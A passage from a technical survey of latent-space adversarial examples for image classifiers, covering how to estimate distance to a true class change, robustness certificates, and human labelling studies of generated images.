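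The penalty also doesn't enforce the limit strictly. It averages the excess over the whole image, so a large change in a small area adds little to the penalty. If 1% of the pixels went beyond the limit by half the full range, the penalty would be 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05, while a classifier's loss can easily rise by several units when its answer changes. Shaar and colleagues chose a soft penalty because clipping the pixels and encoding the image again would not preserve the structure of the code. Some pixels may exceed the limit even before the search starts, because the VAE doesn't reproduce the photograph exactly.

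Even a strict pixel limit would only make a change of class unlikely. At a limit half as large, Bartoldson and colleagues found many attacked images that no longer fitted their original labels. Those were tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, in which a small change can hide an object more easily than in the larger ImageNet ones. But some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ only in details such as an animal's markings, and a smooth change of colour could blur some of those distinctions. The 89.9% figure measures how often the networks' answers stopped matching the original label, and the pixel limit is the reason to believe the label was still right.

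## Measuring how far a latent code lies from a change of class

The distance to a true class change would often show whether a latent search has fooled the classifier or changed the class. For a code z, this distance is

D(z) = min { ‖ζ‖ : o(G(z + ζ)) is neither o(G(z)) nor ⊥ }

or the length of the shortest move that turns the image into a recognisable member of another class. If D(z) is 0.5, every recognisable image closer than 0.5 to z still has the starting label. A changed answer on such an image is the classifier's mistake, and a certificate with a radius below 0.5 covers no second class. Computing D(z) exactly would take the true label of every nearby image, so researchers estimate it.

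### Curves with a computable label

Kindermans and Staats designed Squiggles so that a program could supply those labels. They did most of their analysis on a version called SineNet, in which a code has 1,200 numbers that describe 300 waves. Each wave has a horizontal amplitude a, a vertical amplitude b, a frequency ω and a phase φ. Adding the waves gives a curve:

(x(t), y(t)) = Σ (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), for t from −2 to 2

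1. The program computes 100 points along the curve.
2. It joins the points with straight lines and checks whether the resulting path crosses itself. The answer is the label.
3. It scales and centres the points in an image of 60 × 60 pixels, then sets the brightness of each pixel by its distance from the nearest point.

The first and third steps are differentiable, so a search can use the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to the code. The label has no useful gradient because it jumps from one value to the other, but the program can recompute it for any code.

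To estimate D(z), Kindermans and Staats start at z, take 100 gradient steps towards codes that a classifier would put in the opposite class, and recompute the label. They repeat this for nine radii, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8, and record the smallest radius at which the label changes. They use the classifier only to choose the search direction and rely on the computed label to determine whether the curve has changed class. They also steer the search with a classifier trained on a different family of curves, so that it is less likely to share the errors of the classifier they are studying.

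If the label differs at the end of the search, the recorded radius is an upper bound on D(z), since a closer class change may lie in a direction the search never took. If the label stays the same, the search gives no bound. Even when the label changes, the bound can be loose, since the search may record a radius of 0.6 when the label changed at 0.31. One could tighten it by repeatedly halving the line between the start and the end of the search and recomputing the label at each midpoint. Ten halvings would locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length.

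About 6% of ordinary samples had a class change within 0.01875, the smallest radius tried. Two random latent codes typically lie about 61 apart, more than 3,000 times as far. A ResNet-34 classifier trained on 66 million different images got 98.75% of test images right, and 53% of the samples it got wrong were within 0.01875 of a class change. These figures imply an error rate of about 11% for samples that close to a class change and about 0.6% for the rest.

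About 6% of balls of radius 0.01875 contain both classes, so a certificate for any of these balls must be wrong somewhere in it. The search can miss class changes but can't report false ones, so the true share is at least this large, apart from sampling error. Even a perfect classifier could therefore be certified at this radius on at most about 94% of codes, and more training data would not raise that limit.

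Kindermans and Staats then attacked the classifier in latent space and scored each answer against the recomputed label. Accuracy was lowest at a radius of 0.075, where it was still 94.8%. A pixel attack of ℓ2 size 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The two sizes are in different units, so they don't by themselves show that the latent attack was milder. The images misclassified in the latent search lay closer to a class change than ordinary samples did, and people would find many of them ambiguous. The images misclassified under the pixel attack were about as far from a class change as ordinary samples and often showed an obvious crossing.

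Beyond 0.075, accuracy rose again. Accuracy on the worst image in the ball can't rise with the radius, since a larger ball contains every code in a smaller one. The search looks for a code that changes the classifier's answer, and in a larger ball it also changes the true label more often. It can move the curve well past the boundary between the classes, where the new class is easy to see and the classifier labels it correctly. The 94.8% therefore probably overstates the classifier's accuracy on the worst code within 0.075, because the search may have passed through codes the classifier gets wrong before ending at an easy image.

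At 120 × 120 pixels, accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the most damaging latent attack lowered it only to 98.62%. Many of the earlier errors were probably crossings too small to make out at the lower resolution. The label depends only on the 100 points, so drawing them in more detail leaves every D(z) unchanged, and with it the 94% limit on certificates.

### Two spheres with a gap between them

If the classes lie apart, every point has a safe radius. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two concentric spheres that Jacobsen and colleagues later used. Each sphere is one class, with radii of 1 and 1.3, usually in 500 dimensions. Every point is 0.3 from the nearest point of the other class, so the share of balls with no class change is 100% for radii below 0.3 and zero from 0.3 upwards.

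At some radii below 0.3, no single classifier can be certified at every point. Take a point on the inner sphere and the point directly outside it on the outer sphere, and draw a ball of radius 0.2 around each. Both balls contain the point halfway between, at distance 1.15 from the centre. That point belongs to neither class, so moving to it doesn't turn one class into the other, but a classifier can give it only one label and so can't be certified at both original points. A classifier can be certified at all points of both classes only for radii below 0.15.

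A perfect class-conditional generator for these data draws a random normal vector z and returns z/‖z‖ for the inner class or 1.3 · z/‖z‖ for the outer class. Moving z by any distance only moves the point around its own sphere, so its class never changes and D(z) is infinite.

Gilmer and colleagues used this property to search for errors without checking labels. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million test points. They then took gradient steps that raised the classifier's loss, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its sphere, so its true class could not change. The nearest error this search found from a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average.

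They explain the result with a bound that holds for any classifier. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

in n dimensions, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p = 99% and n = 500, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator, so even a small patch of errors gathered around one pole reaches close to most points.

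The bound doesn't rule out a perfect classifier. A network that computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates reached zero error with enough training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on this dataset, with or without an attack. The errors therefore come from imperfect learning, not from classes that lie too close together.

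Much of this may not carry over to photographs or handwriting. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay 6.59 away from a typical digit on average. An ordinary trained network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So a 1% error rate on MNIST doesn't force errors to lie as close as the network's did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

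Kindermans and Staats object to the gap between the classes. A handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 can be indistinguishable, so real classes may touch, and data with separate classes leave out the boundary that a ball around a latent code might cross. They make the same criticism of Stutz and colleagues, who also treated each class as a separate manifold. In Squiggles, both classes share one connected latent space, so some codes lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and a ball of any fixed radius will cross it for some codes. Handwritten digits are probably more like Squiggles than the spheres in this respect.

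### Estimating the distance without a formula

For generated digits and photographs, researchers have several substitutes for a computed label, which fail in different ways.

One can draw a line from z to the code of an image with a different label and look for the point where the class changes. If people could locate that point exactly, its distance from z would be an upper bound on D(z). The bound may be much larger than D(z), because the line leads to one particular image rather than to the nearest boundary. Suppose that a code has ten coordinates, that the class changes where z₁ = 0, and that z₁ = 0.2 at the starting code. The other image has z₁ = −1, and its remaining nine coordinates lie a Euclidean distance of 4.24 from those of the starting code, which is typical of two random normal codes. The line is then 4.41 long and crosses the boundary a sixth of the way along, at a distance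 of 0.73, whereas the nearest boundary point is 0.2 away.

The direction in which a code moves matters even in two dimensions. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) describes a generator that turns two-coordinate codes into spectrograms (pictures of sound) of gerbil calls. The spectrogram changed little when the code moved roughly parallel to an apparent class boundary and changed sharply when the code crossed it. An abrupt change is a useful sign of where the class may change, but the class can also change gradually, as when an 8 slowly loses part of its lower loop.

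A straight line can also pass through codes that did not occur in training, where the generator may produce smudges or a third digit. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, avoid much of this by using curved paths. In their example path from a 7 to a 0, the digit changes only where the training data cover the latent space well.

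A substitute that takes less computation is to encode all the labelled images and measure the distance from z to the closest code with a different label. This distance is an upper bound on D(z), provided that the generator turns that code back into a recognisable image of its class. Labelled images are sparse in a space with many dimensions, so the bound can again be far too large. For the spheres, the nearest of 10,000 random points on the outer sphere is typically about 1.5 from a point on the inner sphere, although the outer sphere is only 0.3 away. The error would be smaller with ten coordinates than with 500, but a designer who chose the radius this way would still tend to make it too large.

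The third substitute is a second classifier that acts as judge. It can label every code that a search visits, so the search finds much closer class changes than a list of labelled images can. But the resulting distance is no longer an upper or lower bound on the true one. The estimate is too short if the judge mistakenly assigns an image near z to another class, and a search that tries to change the judge's answer will look for such images. The estimate is too long if the judge misses a real change. The judge also misses errors in the classifier under test when both make the same mistakes, as networks trained on the same data often do.

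Kindermans and Staats avoided this problem because their second classifier was never used to assign labels. One could test a judge on their data before trusting it elsewhere, by comparing the distance at which the judge's answer changes with the distance at which the computed label changes.

Automated scores for generated images do not measure how close an image is to changing class. *Generative Modeling of Discrete Data Using Geometric Latent Subspaces* (2026) scores generated digits by averaging a classifier's highest class probability for each one. A clean 9 scores high even if it began as an 8, so the score measures how much an image looks like some digit, not whether it kept its class. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) filters images by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how similar two images look, and acknowledges that this only approximates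 similarity of meaning.

### Distance to a change of prediction

In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) measure how far a latent code must move before the classifier's prediction changes. They train a separate generator for each class and take an image's true label from the generator that produced it, so an image from the "female" generator counts as female wherever its code lies.

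F(z) denotes this distance. If F(z) is smaller than D(z), the image is either an on-manifold adversarial example or unrecognisable. If F(z) is larger, the ball of radius F(z) contains an invariance-based adversarial example. A larger F(z) is therefore better only up to D(z). Buzhinsky and colleagues treat larger values as always better, which is right if their generators never produce an image of the wrong class.

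They searched with gradient steps, as Stutz and colleagues did, and shrank the allowed radius after each success to look for a closer change. The table shows the average distances they found for five classifiers that predict gender from photographs of faces. Both kinds of distance are ℓ2 lengths divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, and the latent distances start from the codes of real photographs.

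| Training | Accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 |
| Several passes | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 |
| Visible noise added | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
| Augmentation and noise | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 |

Training with noise more than tripled the pixel distance but not the latent distance, which follows accuracy almost exactly. Buzhinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern for photographs of bedrooms and churches, though not for digits. The pattern fits the view of Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors. It would also arise if accurate classifiers change their answers close to where the true class changes, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the distances alone.

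Human judgements give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella in which artificial images were more likely to be invalid if they made a good classifier fail than if they made a poor one fail.

Buzhinsky and colleagues saw signs of this themselves. In one setting, about half of the smallest changes that fooled the face classifiers contained visible artefacts. On digits, the search had to move so far that it reached codes the generators had not been trained on. The distances measured on digits may therefore reflect the generators' failures more than the classifiers'.

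The distances in the table are also measured from a shortened version of the photograph's code. Buzhinsky and colleagues shorten the code first, in this setting by 10.6%, because adding a change to a code usually makes it longer and less typical. All their face codes have length 1 on the table's scale, so the shortening alone moves the code by 0.106, which is more than any latent distance listed. The changed image can lie up to about 0.2 from the original code, so a certificate centred on the original code would need a larger radius than the table suggests to include it.

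### Why distances in different generators don't compare

A latent distance is meaningful only for the generator in which it is measured. Suppose that codes have two coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that a generator produces class B wherever z₁ is above 2 and class A everywhere else. The code (1, 0) is then 1 away from a class change. We can build a second generator by rotating each code about the origin by 90° × (r − 1), where r is the code's distance from the origin. The code (1, 0) stays in place, while (2, 0), the nearest point on the class boundary, moves to (0, 2).

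Turning codes around the centre doesn't change a standard normal distribution, so the second generator draws the same images with the same probabilities, and image quality tests can't distinguish the two. But the nearest class change is now about 2.1 from (1, 0). A certificate of radius 1.5 around that point covers two classes in the first generator and only one in the second.

Syrota and colleagues show that this problem is general. Training can settle on any of many latent spaces that fit the data equally well, and straight-line distances agree between these spaces only if the set of generated images has no curvature. They trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For both digits and faces, straight-line distances varied clearly more between models than distances measured along the set of generated images.

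To measure along the images, one decodes a path between two codes, adds up the small changes from each image to the next, and finds the path with the smallest total:

d(z₁, z₂) = min over paths γ from z₁ to z₂ of ∫ ‖(d/dt) G(γ(t))‖ dt

The twist in the example leaves this distance unchanged, because both generators produce the same images. Computing it takes an optimisation for every pair of codes. The theory also requires that no two codes give the same image, which an ordinary VAE doesn't guarantee. The distance depends on how small changes in an image are measured, too. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that most data come with natural units. For pixels, the natural unit is brightness, and differences in brightness are a poor guide to class.

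Even for a single generator, the norm and the scaling can change a comparison. Buzhinsky and colleagues divide latent distances by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 64 for digits and 511 for faces. Their least-trained classifier has an average scaled distance of 0.306 on digits and 0.080 on faces, so digits seem to need changes 3.8 times as large. Without the scaling, the distances are 2.45 and 1.81, a ratio of only 1.4. Stutz and colleagues use a box that limits the change in each of ten coordinates to 0.3, so its corners lie 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, from the centre. The box can therefore include class changes that a round ball of radius 0.3 would miss.

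Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tried to make search steps comparable across generators. They generated 1,000 codes with each generator, measured the range of the values, and set the initial step of their search to a fixed fraction of that range. Using the larger of two fractions, they searched for misclassified digits and asked people what the images showed. Among the images that people recognised as digits, 49% kept the starting digit for a VAE, 63% for a GAN and 34% for Stable Diffusion. The searches could lengthen their steps when they stalled, so the final distances also differed, but steps scaled in this way did not carry the same risk of changing the digit in each generator.

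A ratio of distances within one generator is easier to compare across generators than a distance. If the median distance to a class change is 0.4, a radius of 0.1 is a quarter of it, and doubling every code doubles both numbers but leaves the ratio unchanged. The share of balls in which a search has found a class change, such as the 6% for Squiggles, also has no units. The twist changes both figures because it changes the shape of each ball and not just its size, so one has to measure both again whenever the generator is retrained.

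## Asking people which class a generated image shows

Every automatic substitute for a true label can fail without warning, so the last check on a latent ball is to generate images from it and ask people which class each one shows. The result depends on which images people see, what the researcher asks them and how disagreements are counted. Published studies differ on all three, and the share of valid images that keep their class ranges from 9% to 100%.

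### Class, validity and visible alteration

Researchers have asked people which class an image shows, whether it is a valid image, and whether it looks altered. Only the first question tests whether a latent move changed the true label.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list. They distinguish this from realism, since a digitally altered photograph of a dog may look very unrealistic and still be recognisable. The table shows how the answers to the three questions can differ for images generated from codes near that of an 8.

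| Generated image | Which digit is it? | Is it a valid digit? | Does it look altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean 9 | 9, so the class has changed | Yes | No |
| An 8 covered in static | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| A neatly drawn letter B | None | No | No |
| A grey smudge | None | No | Probably |

If a study asked people only whether an image had been altered, they would accept the 9 and reject the noisy 8, even though the 9 is the image that invalidates a certificate for 8. The pilot study by Zhao and colleagues had a similar gap.

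If the answer choices include "none of these", asking people for an image's class also determines whether the image is valid. Asking whether the image was altered matters when an attacker has to avoid suspicion, but not for a latent-ball certificate, which is meant to cover tilted and thickened digits that differ visibly from the original.

### Choosing the images to label

The first image to label is G(z), at the centre of the ball. If people don't see class y in it, the certificate is already wrong at z, and labels for the other images can't show whether moving the code changed the class.

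Random draws estimate the share of the ball that has changed class, provided the codes are spread evenly over the ball. With ten coordinates, most of these codes lie near the edge, because the ball's volume grows with the tenth power of its radius. About 65% lie in the outermost tenth of the radius and only 0.1% in the inner half. With two coordinates, only 19% lie in the outermost tenth, so it is worth labeling some extra images from the edge, where the class is most likely to have changed, and reporting them separately so that they don't inflate the estimated share.

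In a ball with a valid certificate, the classifier f gives the same answer for every code, so any image there whose true class changes is an invariance-based adversarial example. A search for the worst cases therefore can't rely on changes in f's answer and needs another guide, such as a second classifier, which Kindermans and Staats used, or the code of a labelled image from another class. People then label the images on which the second classifier changes its answer.

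Without a certificate, one should also label the images on which f itself changes its answer, since some of those answers may be correct.

### The question, the raters and the controls

A neutral question such as "Which digit does this image show?" is better than "Is this still an 8?", from which raters can guess what the researcher expects. Raters also shouldn't see the original image next to the new one, because an unclear digit looks more like an 8 when it is beside a clear 8.

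For digits, the answer options can include all ten classes, "none of these" and "could be more than one". The last two need to be separate because a smudge is not evidence of a class change, but an image that could be an 8 or a 9 suggests that the ball reaches the boundary between those classes.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to list, so Riccio and Tonella offered four options: the expected class, the class that the classifier had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Answers from such a short list can show whether the image kept its class, but they can't identify an unlisted class that replaced it. Naming the expected class among so few options may also prompt people to see it.

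Using several raters per image protects against occasional mistakes. If each rater misreads a clear image 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three raters is wrong at most about 0.7% of the time and the majority of five at most about 0.1%. With two raters, about 10% of clear images end in disagreement. But raters don't err independently on unclear images, like many in the study by Song and colleagues, so extra raters help measure the ambiguity of those images but can't remove it.

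Control images serve different purposes:

- Real images with known labels show how often the raters are wrong.
- Images generated from unmoved codes show how often the generator draws the wrong class without any help from a search.
- Attention checks, with an answer that nobody could miss, identify raters who are clicking at random.

The first kind of control matters because raters' majority vote sometimes differs from the label even on real images. In the test by Song and colleagues, this happened for 0.4% of MNIST digits. At that rate, a study of 300 images that all kept their class would still have about a 70% chance of showing at least one apparent change. Researchers should therefore have a second group of raters check every apparent change before counting it.

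Attention checks and screening also remove many people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol for online studies of altered images. In its first experiment, only 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings. Seventeen failed a colour-vision test despite declaring normal colour vision, 16 failed a comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 left or had technical problems. The attention checks were three badly distorted photographs and three pictures with written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two of the six was excluded. All six came in the first three quarters of the session so that otherwise careful raters would not be excluded because they were tired.

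Their participants rated 106 images in about 18 minutes, or about one every ten seconds, and were paid £9 an hour. At that speed and pay, collecting five labels for each of 300 images would take a little over four hours and cost less than £40, before platform fees and rejected raters.

### Split votes

When raters disagreed about an image's class, Song and colleagues took the majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only if 70% of raters agreed on the new one. Riccio and Tonella used two raters and dropped an image if only one of them saw a member of the classifier's domain.

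Dropping images with split votes makes the boundary between classes look cleaner than it is, because an image between two classes is more likely to split the vote than a clear one. It is safer to keep split votes as a separate outcome and report two results, one that counts the class as unchanged for all of these images and one that counts it as changed. If the two results lead to different conclusions, the study needs more raters.

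### What the counts can prove

Suppose that people label 300 images drawn at random from a ball and none of them has changed class. If a share q of the ball had changed, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the ball has changed class. For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of images is a good approximation. A single changed image among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

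This limits the share of changed images but gives no information about the worst point in the ball, which a certificate must cover. In the earlier ten-coordinate example, a sample of 300 random images would contain no class B images about 15% of the time. With 100 coordinates, no random sample of a practical size would include one.

The conclusions that 300 codes can support also depend on how many balls the codes come from. Drawing one code from each of 300 balls gives an estimate of the average share of changed images, but not of the number of balls that contain a change. If the true class changed over 0.5% of every ball's volume, every certificate would be wrong somewhere, yet a sample of one image per ball would contain no changed image 22% of the time. Drawing 30 codes from each of ten balls gives less information than 300 independent draws would, because one ball near a class boundary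 may contribute many changed images and the other nine none. For a claim about all codes, the effective sample size is therefore closer to ten than to 300.

To evaluate claims about certificates, one must estimate how many balls contain a change of true class. One can search 100 randomly chosen balls and ask people about the most suspicious image from each. If they confirm a change of class in ten balls, then with 95% confidence at least 5.5% of all balls contain such a change. If so, a perfect classifier could have certificates for at most 94.5% of codes, and a classifier with certificates for 98% of codes must be wrong somewhere in at least 3.5% of the balls.

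If the search finds no change in any of the 100 balls, the 3% limit applies only to the share of balls where this search would find one. The share that contain a change could be much higher, because a weak search misses most of them. Labels from people can therefore disprove a claim that the balls contain no class changes, but they can't prove it.

### Test generators that changed the class

In software engineering, a test generator is a tool that searches for inputs on which a program fails. Test generators for image classifiers usually label each new image with the class of the image it started from. Riccio and Tonella checked whether these labels were still correct for five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad adds a random number to one coordinate of a latent code. Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generator's first layers, and DeepJanus changes the control points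 of a digit drawn as vector graphics.

Every search started from a 5 in MNIST or SVHN, or from a pizza in ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images per digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which has no way to represent ImageNet photographs. The researchers recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each image to two of them. The paper gives the results as percentages of the images on which raters agreed. Converted back to counts out of 100 misclassified images, they are roughly:

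| Tool | MNIST: both raters saw a digit | MNIST: still a 5 | SVHN: both raters saw a digit | SVHN: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 75 | 69 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 98 | 70 | 35 |
| Sinvad | 96 | 56 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 | 50 | 61 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 96 | 89 | 46 | 4 |

On MNIST, the two tools that use generative models made digits that people could read, but only about half were still 5s. The classifier may well have been right about many of the others. On SVHN, Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but almost none still showed a 5.

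Split votes hardly affect that conclusion. The paper reports that 9% of Sinvad's valid SVHN images kept their label, but this excludes 26 images on which raters disagreed about validity. Even if all 26 had kept their label of 5, the share would be only 32 out of 100. For Feature Perturbations on SVHN, the same calculation gives a range of 28 to 53 out of 100, so it is unclear whether most images kept their class.

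The DLFuzz result on SVHN is probably due to a fault in the study. DLFuzz changes pixels as little as possible, and on MNIST it left nearly every 5 intact, so it is unlikely to have turned half of the readable house numbers into other digits. SVHN photographs are tiny, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread many of the originals too. Riccio and Tonella report no human labels for the unmodified 5s, so we can't separate misreadings from real changes. The same doubt applies to the other SVHN figures, though misreading alone can't explain why Sinvad left so many fewer 5s intact than DLFuzz did.

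They also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a VAE on the classifier's training data and rejects any image that the VAE reconstructs badly. DAIV sets its threshold by comparing the training data with an unrelated dataset, while SelfOracle sets its threshold to reject only 0.01% of training images. Overall, the validators agreed with people about validity 78% of the time.

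The two validators rejected some valid images and accepted some invalid ones. On MNIST, DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read, because DLFuzz had left faint noise on the black background. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, but raters agreed on ten of Sinvad's images and said that four of these showed no real object.

Even a validator that always matched people's judgements of validity would not solve the labelling problem. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's SVHN images, and most of those images were readable house numbers. Reconstruction error measures whether an image resembles the training data, and a 6 resembles the training data as much as a 5 does.

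### The benchmark with 364 participants

Maryam and colleagues ran a larger study in December 2024 that used the same search for every generator. The search keeps 25 latent codes and picks the ten whose images the classifier is closest to misclassifying. It then combines and perturbs these to make new codes, keeping every coordinate within the range of values observed for that generator. It stops at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds.

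The study had 364 raters, and two of them judged each image. The VAEs were unconditional, while the GANs were conditioned on a class label and Stable Diffusion on a text prompt. The table gives the number of misclassified images that still showed their starting class, according to the raters. It covers only searches that began with the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
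|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Across both step sizes, the searches produced 1,819 misclassified images. People confirmed the starting class for 35% of them. Another 30% were valid images of something else, and the remaining 35% were invalid or split the vote. Counting all 1,819 as classifier errors would have been wrong for at least 30% of them and possibly 65%.

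Giving the generator a class label did not reliably preserve that class in its images. On CIFAR-10, only 5 of 69 images from the class-conditional GAN kept their class, compared with 37 of 87 from Stable Diffusion. According to the paper's text, the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on this dataset, but the paper's own counts give a ratio of about seven.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make images lose their class. Among valid images, the pooled share that kept their class was 55% for the smaller step and 53% for the larger one. We can learn little from this about the size of a latent ball, because a search with a small first step can travel as far as one with a large first step. The search doubles its steps when it stalls and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. Testing the effect of distance would require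 labeling images at several fixed distances from the same starting code.

### Why another study found almost no label changes

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, found that people nearly always agreed that the generated images showed the intended class. They used StyleGAN, in which style variables control broad features, such as the camera angle and furniture in a bedroom, and noise variables control fine detail. The attack changes either the style or the noise variables in small steps that follow the classifier's gradient, until the classifier errs.

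The researchers made 2,400 images with style changes and 2,400 with noise changes, dividing each set equally among ten kinds of scene, cars and cats. Three workers labeled each image, and the majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of the images. Agreement was 98.7% for style changes (about 31 mismatches) and 99.7% for noise changes (about 7). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers explain that style changes are coarser and occasionally made images unrecognisable or led people to choose another class.

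Much of the difference from the digit studies comes from the task, since one stroke can turn an 8 into a 9, but turning a car into a cat takes more than a few small changes. Results also vary by class within a single dataset. At the larger step in the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, Stable Diffusion kept the class in 86% of its valid pizza images but only 56% of its valid teddy bear images.

The classifier under attack also matters. For the scenes, Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier that was right on 87.7% of ordinary test images, so a short search was enough to find mistakes. Untargeted attacks on this dataset took an average of 3.7 steps with the noise variables and 6.8 with the style variables. The MNIST classifier in the 2024 benchmark had 99.46% accuracy, and the VAE search needed 63 rounds on average even with the larger starting step. A longer search has more chances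 to change the image's true class. Classifier accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 classifier was only 86.38% accurate and most images from the VAE and the GAN still no longer showed their original class.

The generators also differ, with StyleGAN producing more detailed images than a plain VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Maryam and colleagues ran the same search on the same CIFAR-10 classifier with three generators. At the larger step, 23% of valid images kept their class with the GAN, 33% with the VAE and 69% with Stable Diffusion.

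Finally, the studies use different denominators for their percentages. Poursaeed and colleagues took a majority vote on each image and divided by all the labelled images. Riccio and Tonella divided by the images that both raters considered valid. The 2024 benchmark divides by all misclassified images to calculate validity and by valid images to calculate label preservation. Comparing the published percentages directly therefore exaggerates some differences and hides others.

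The 99.2% figure has limits too. The workers chose from a list of possible labels, and the paper doesn't describe a "none of these" option. It also gives no class labels for unchanged StyleGAN images, which would show how many of the 38 mismatches existed before the attack.

The researchers ran the same attack on photographs of faces but did not check the labels of the resulting images. The classifier predicted gender, and they noticed that the attack sometimes removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. People use these features to judge gender, so the bedroom and car results can't be assumed to hold for faces.

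In a separate test, workers judged 74.7% of unchanged StyleGAN images to be real, compared with 74.3% after noise changes and 70.8% after style changes. These judgments don't show whether people could tell a bedroom from a church.

None of these studies measured the share of a latent ball whose images keep the original class. They all labelled images that had changed a classifier's answer, and a ball with a valid certificate contains no such images.

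### Whether people notice the alteration

In the SCOOTER protocol, people rate how strongly they suspect that an image has been modified. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example more narrowly than Song and colleagues do, and only for images made from an existing one. The most common human label must stay the same, the classifier must be wrong, and people must find the altered images about as natural as the originals. The experiments test the naturalness condition but not whether the most common human label stays the same.

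Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The 346 participants whose ratings counted were divided among six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps.

| Attack | Method | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real images |
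|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 |

The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if the two averages differed by at most 0.2. The smallest difference was 1.1, for AdvPP, so people noticed the changes made by every attack. AdvPP fooled the classifier on only 8% of the images it tried, compared with 92% for Natural Color Fool, whose colours were the most obvious. The classifier had been adversarially trained, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network.

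These ratings don't measure how many images kept their class. An image of a dog with an unnatural green coat would get a low rating but still show a dog. ACA's ratings are among the better ones, but the class of its images is the most doubtful, because according to Fazlija and colleagues it produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

Their statistical method is still useful for studies that ask people which class an image shows. Finding no significant difference between real and altered images doesn't prove that people can't tell them apart, because the study may have been too small. They therefore use an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is larger than 0.2 and checks whether the data rule this out.

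A non-significant difference does not show that latent-space moves preserve labels. If people see a change of class in 5 of 300 moved images and in none of 300 unmoved ones, the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which many researchers would report as no significant difference. To claim that labels are preserved, researchers should fix an acceptable rate of class changes in advance and show that the upper confidence limit on the rate lies below it.

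The equivalence test needs enough raters. In an earlier proposal, *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) planned to invite 690 people per attack until they knew how many they needed. Simulations based on the first three experiments later showed that 50 were enough to estimate an average rating. That number doesn't apply to a study of class, where the aim is to put an upper limit on how often a rare event happens and the number of images matters more than the number of raters.

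### Vision-language models as judges

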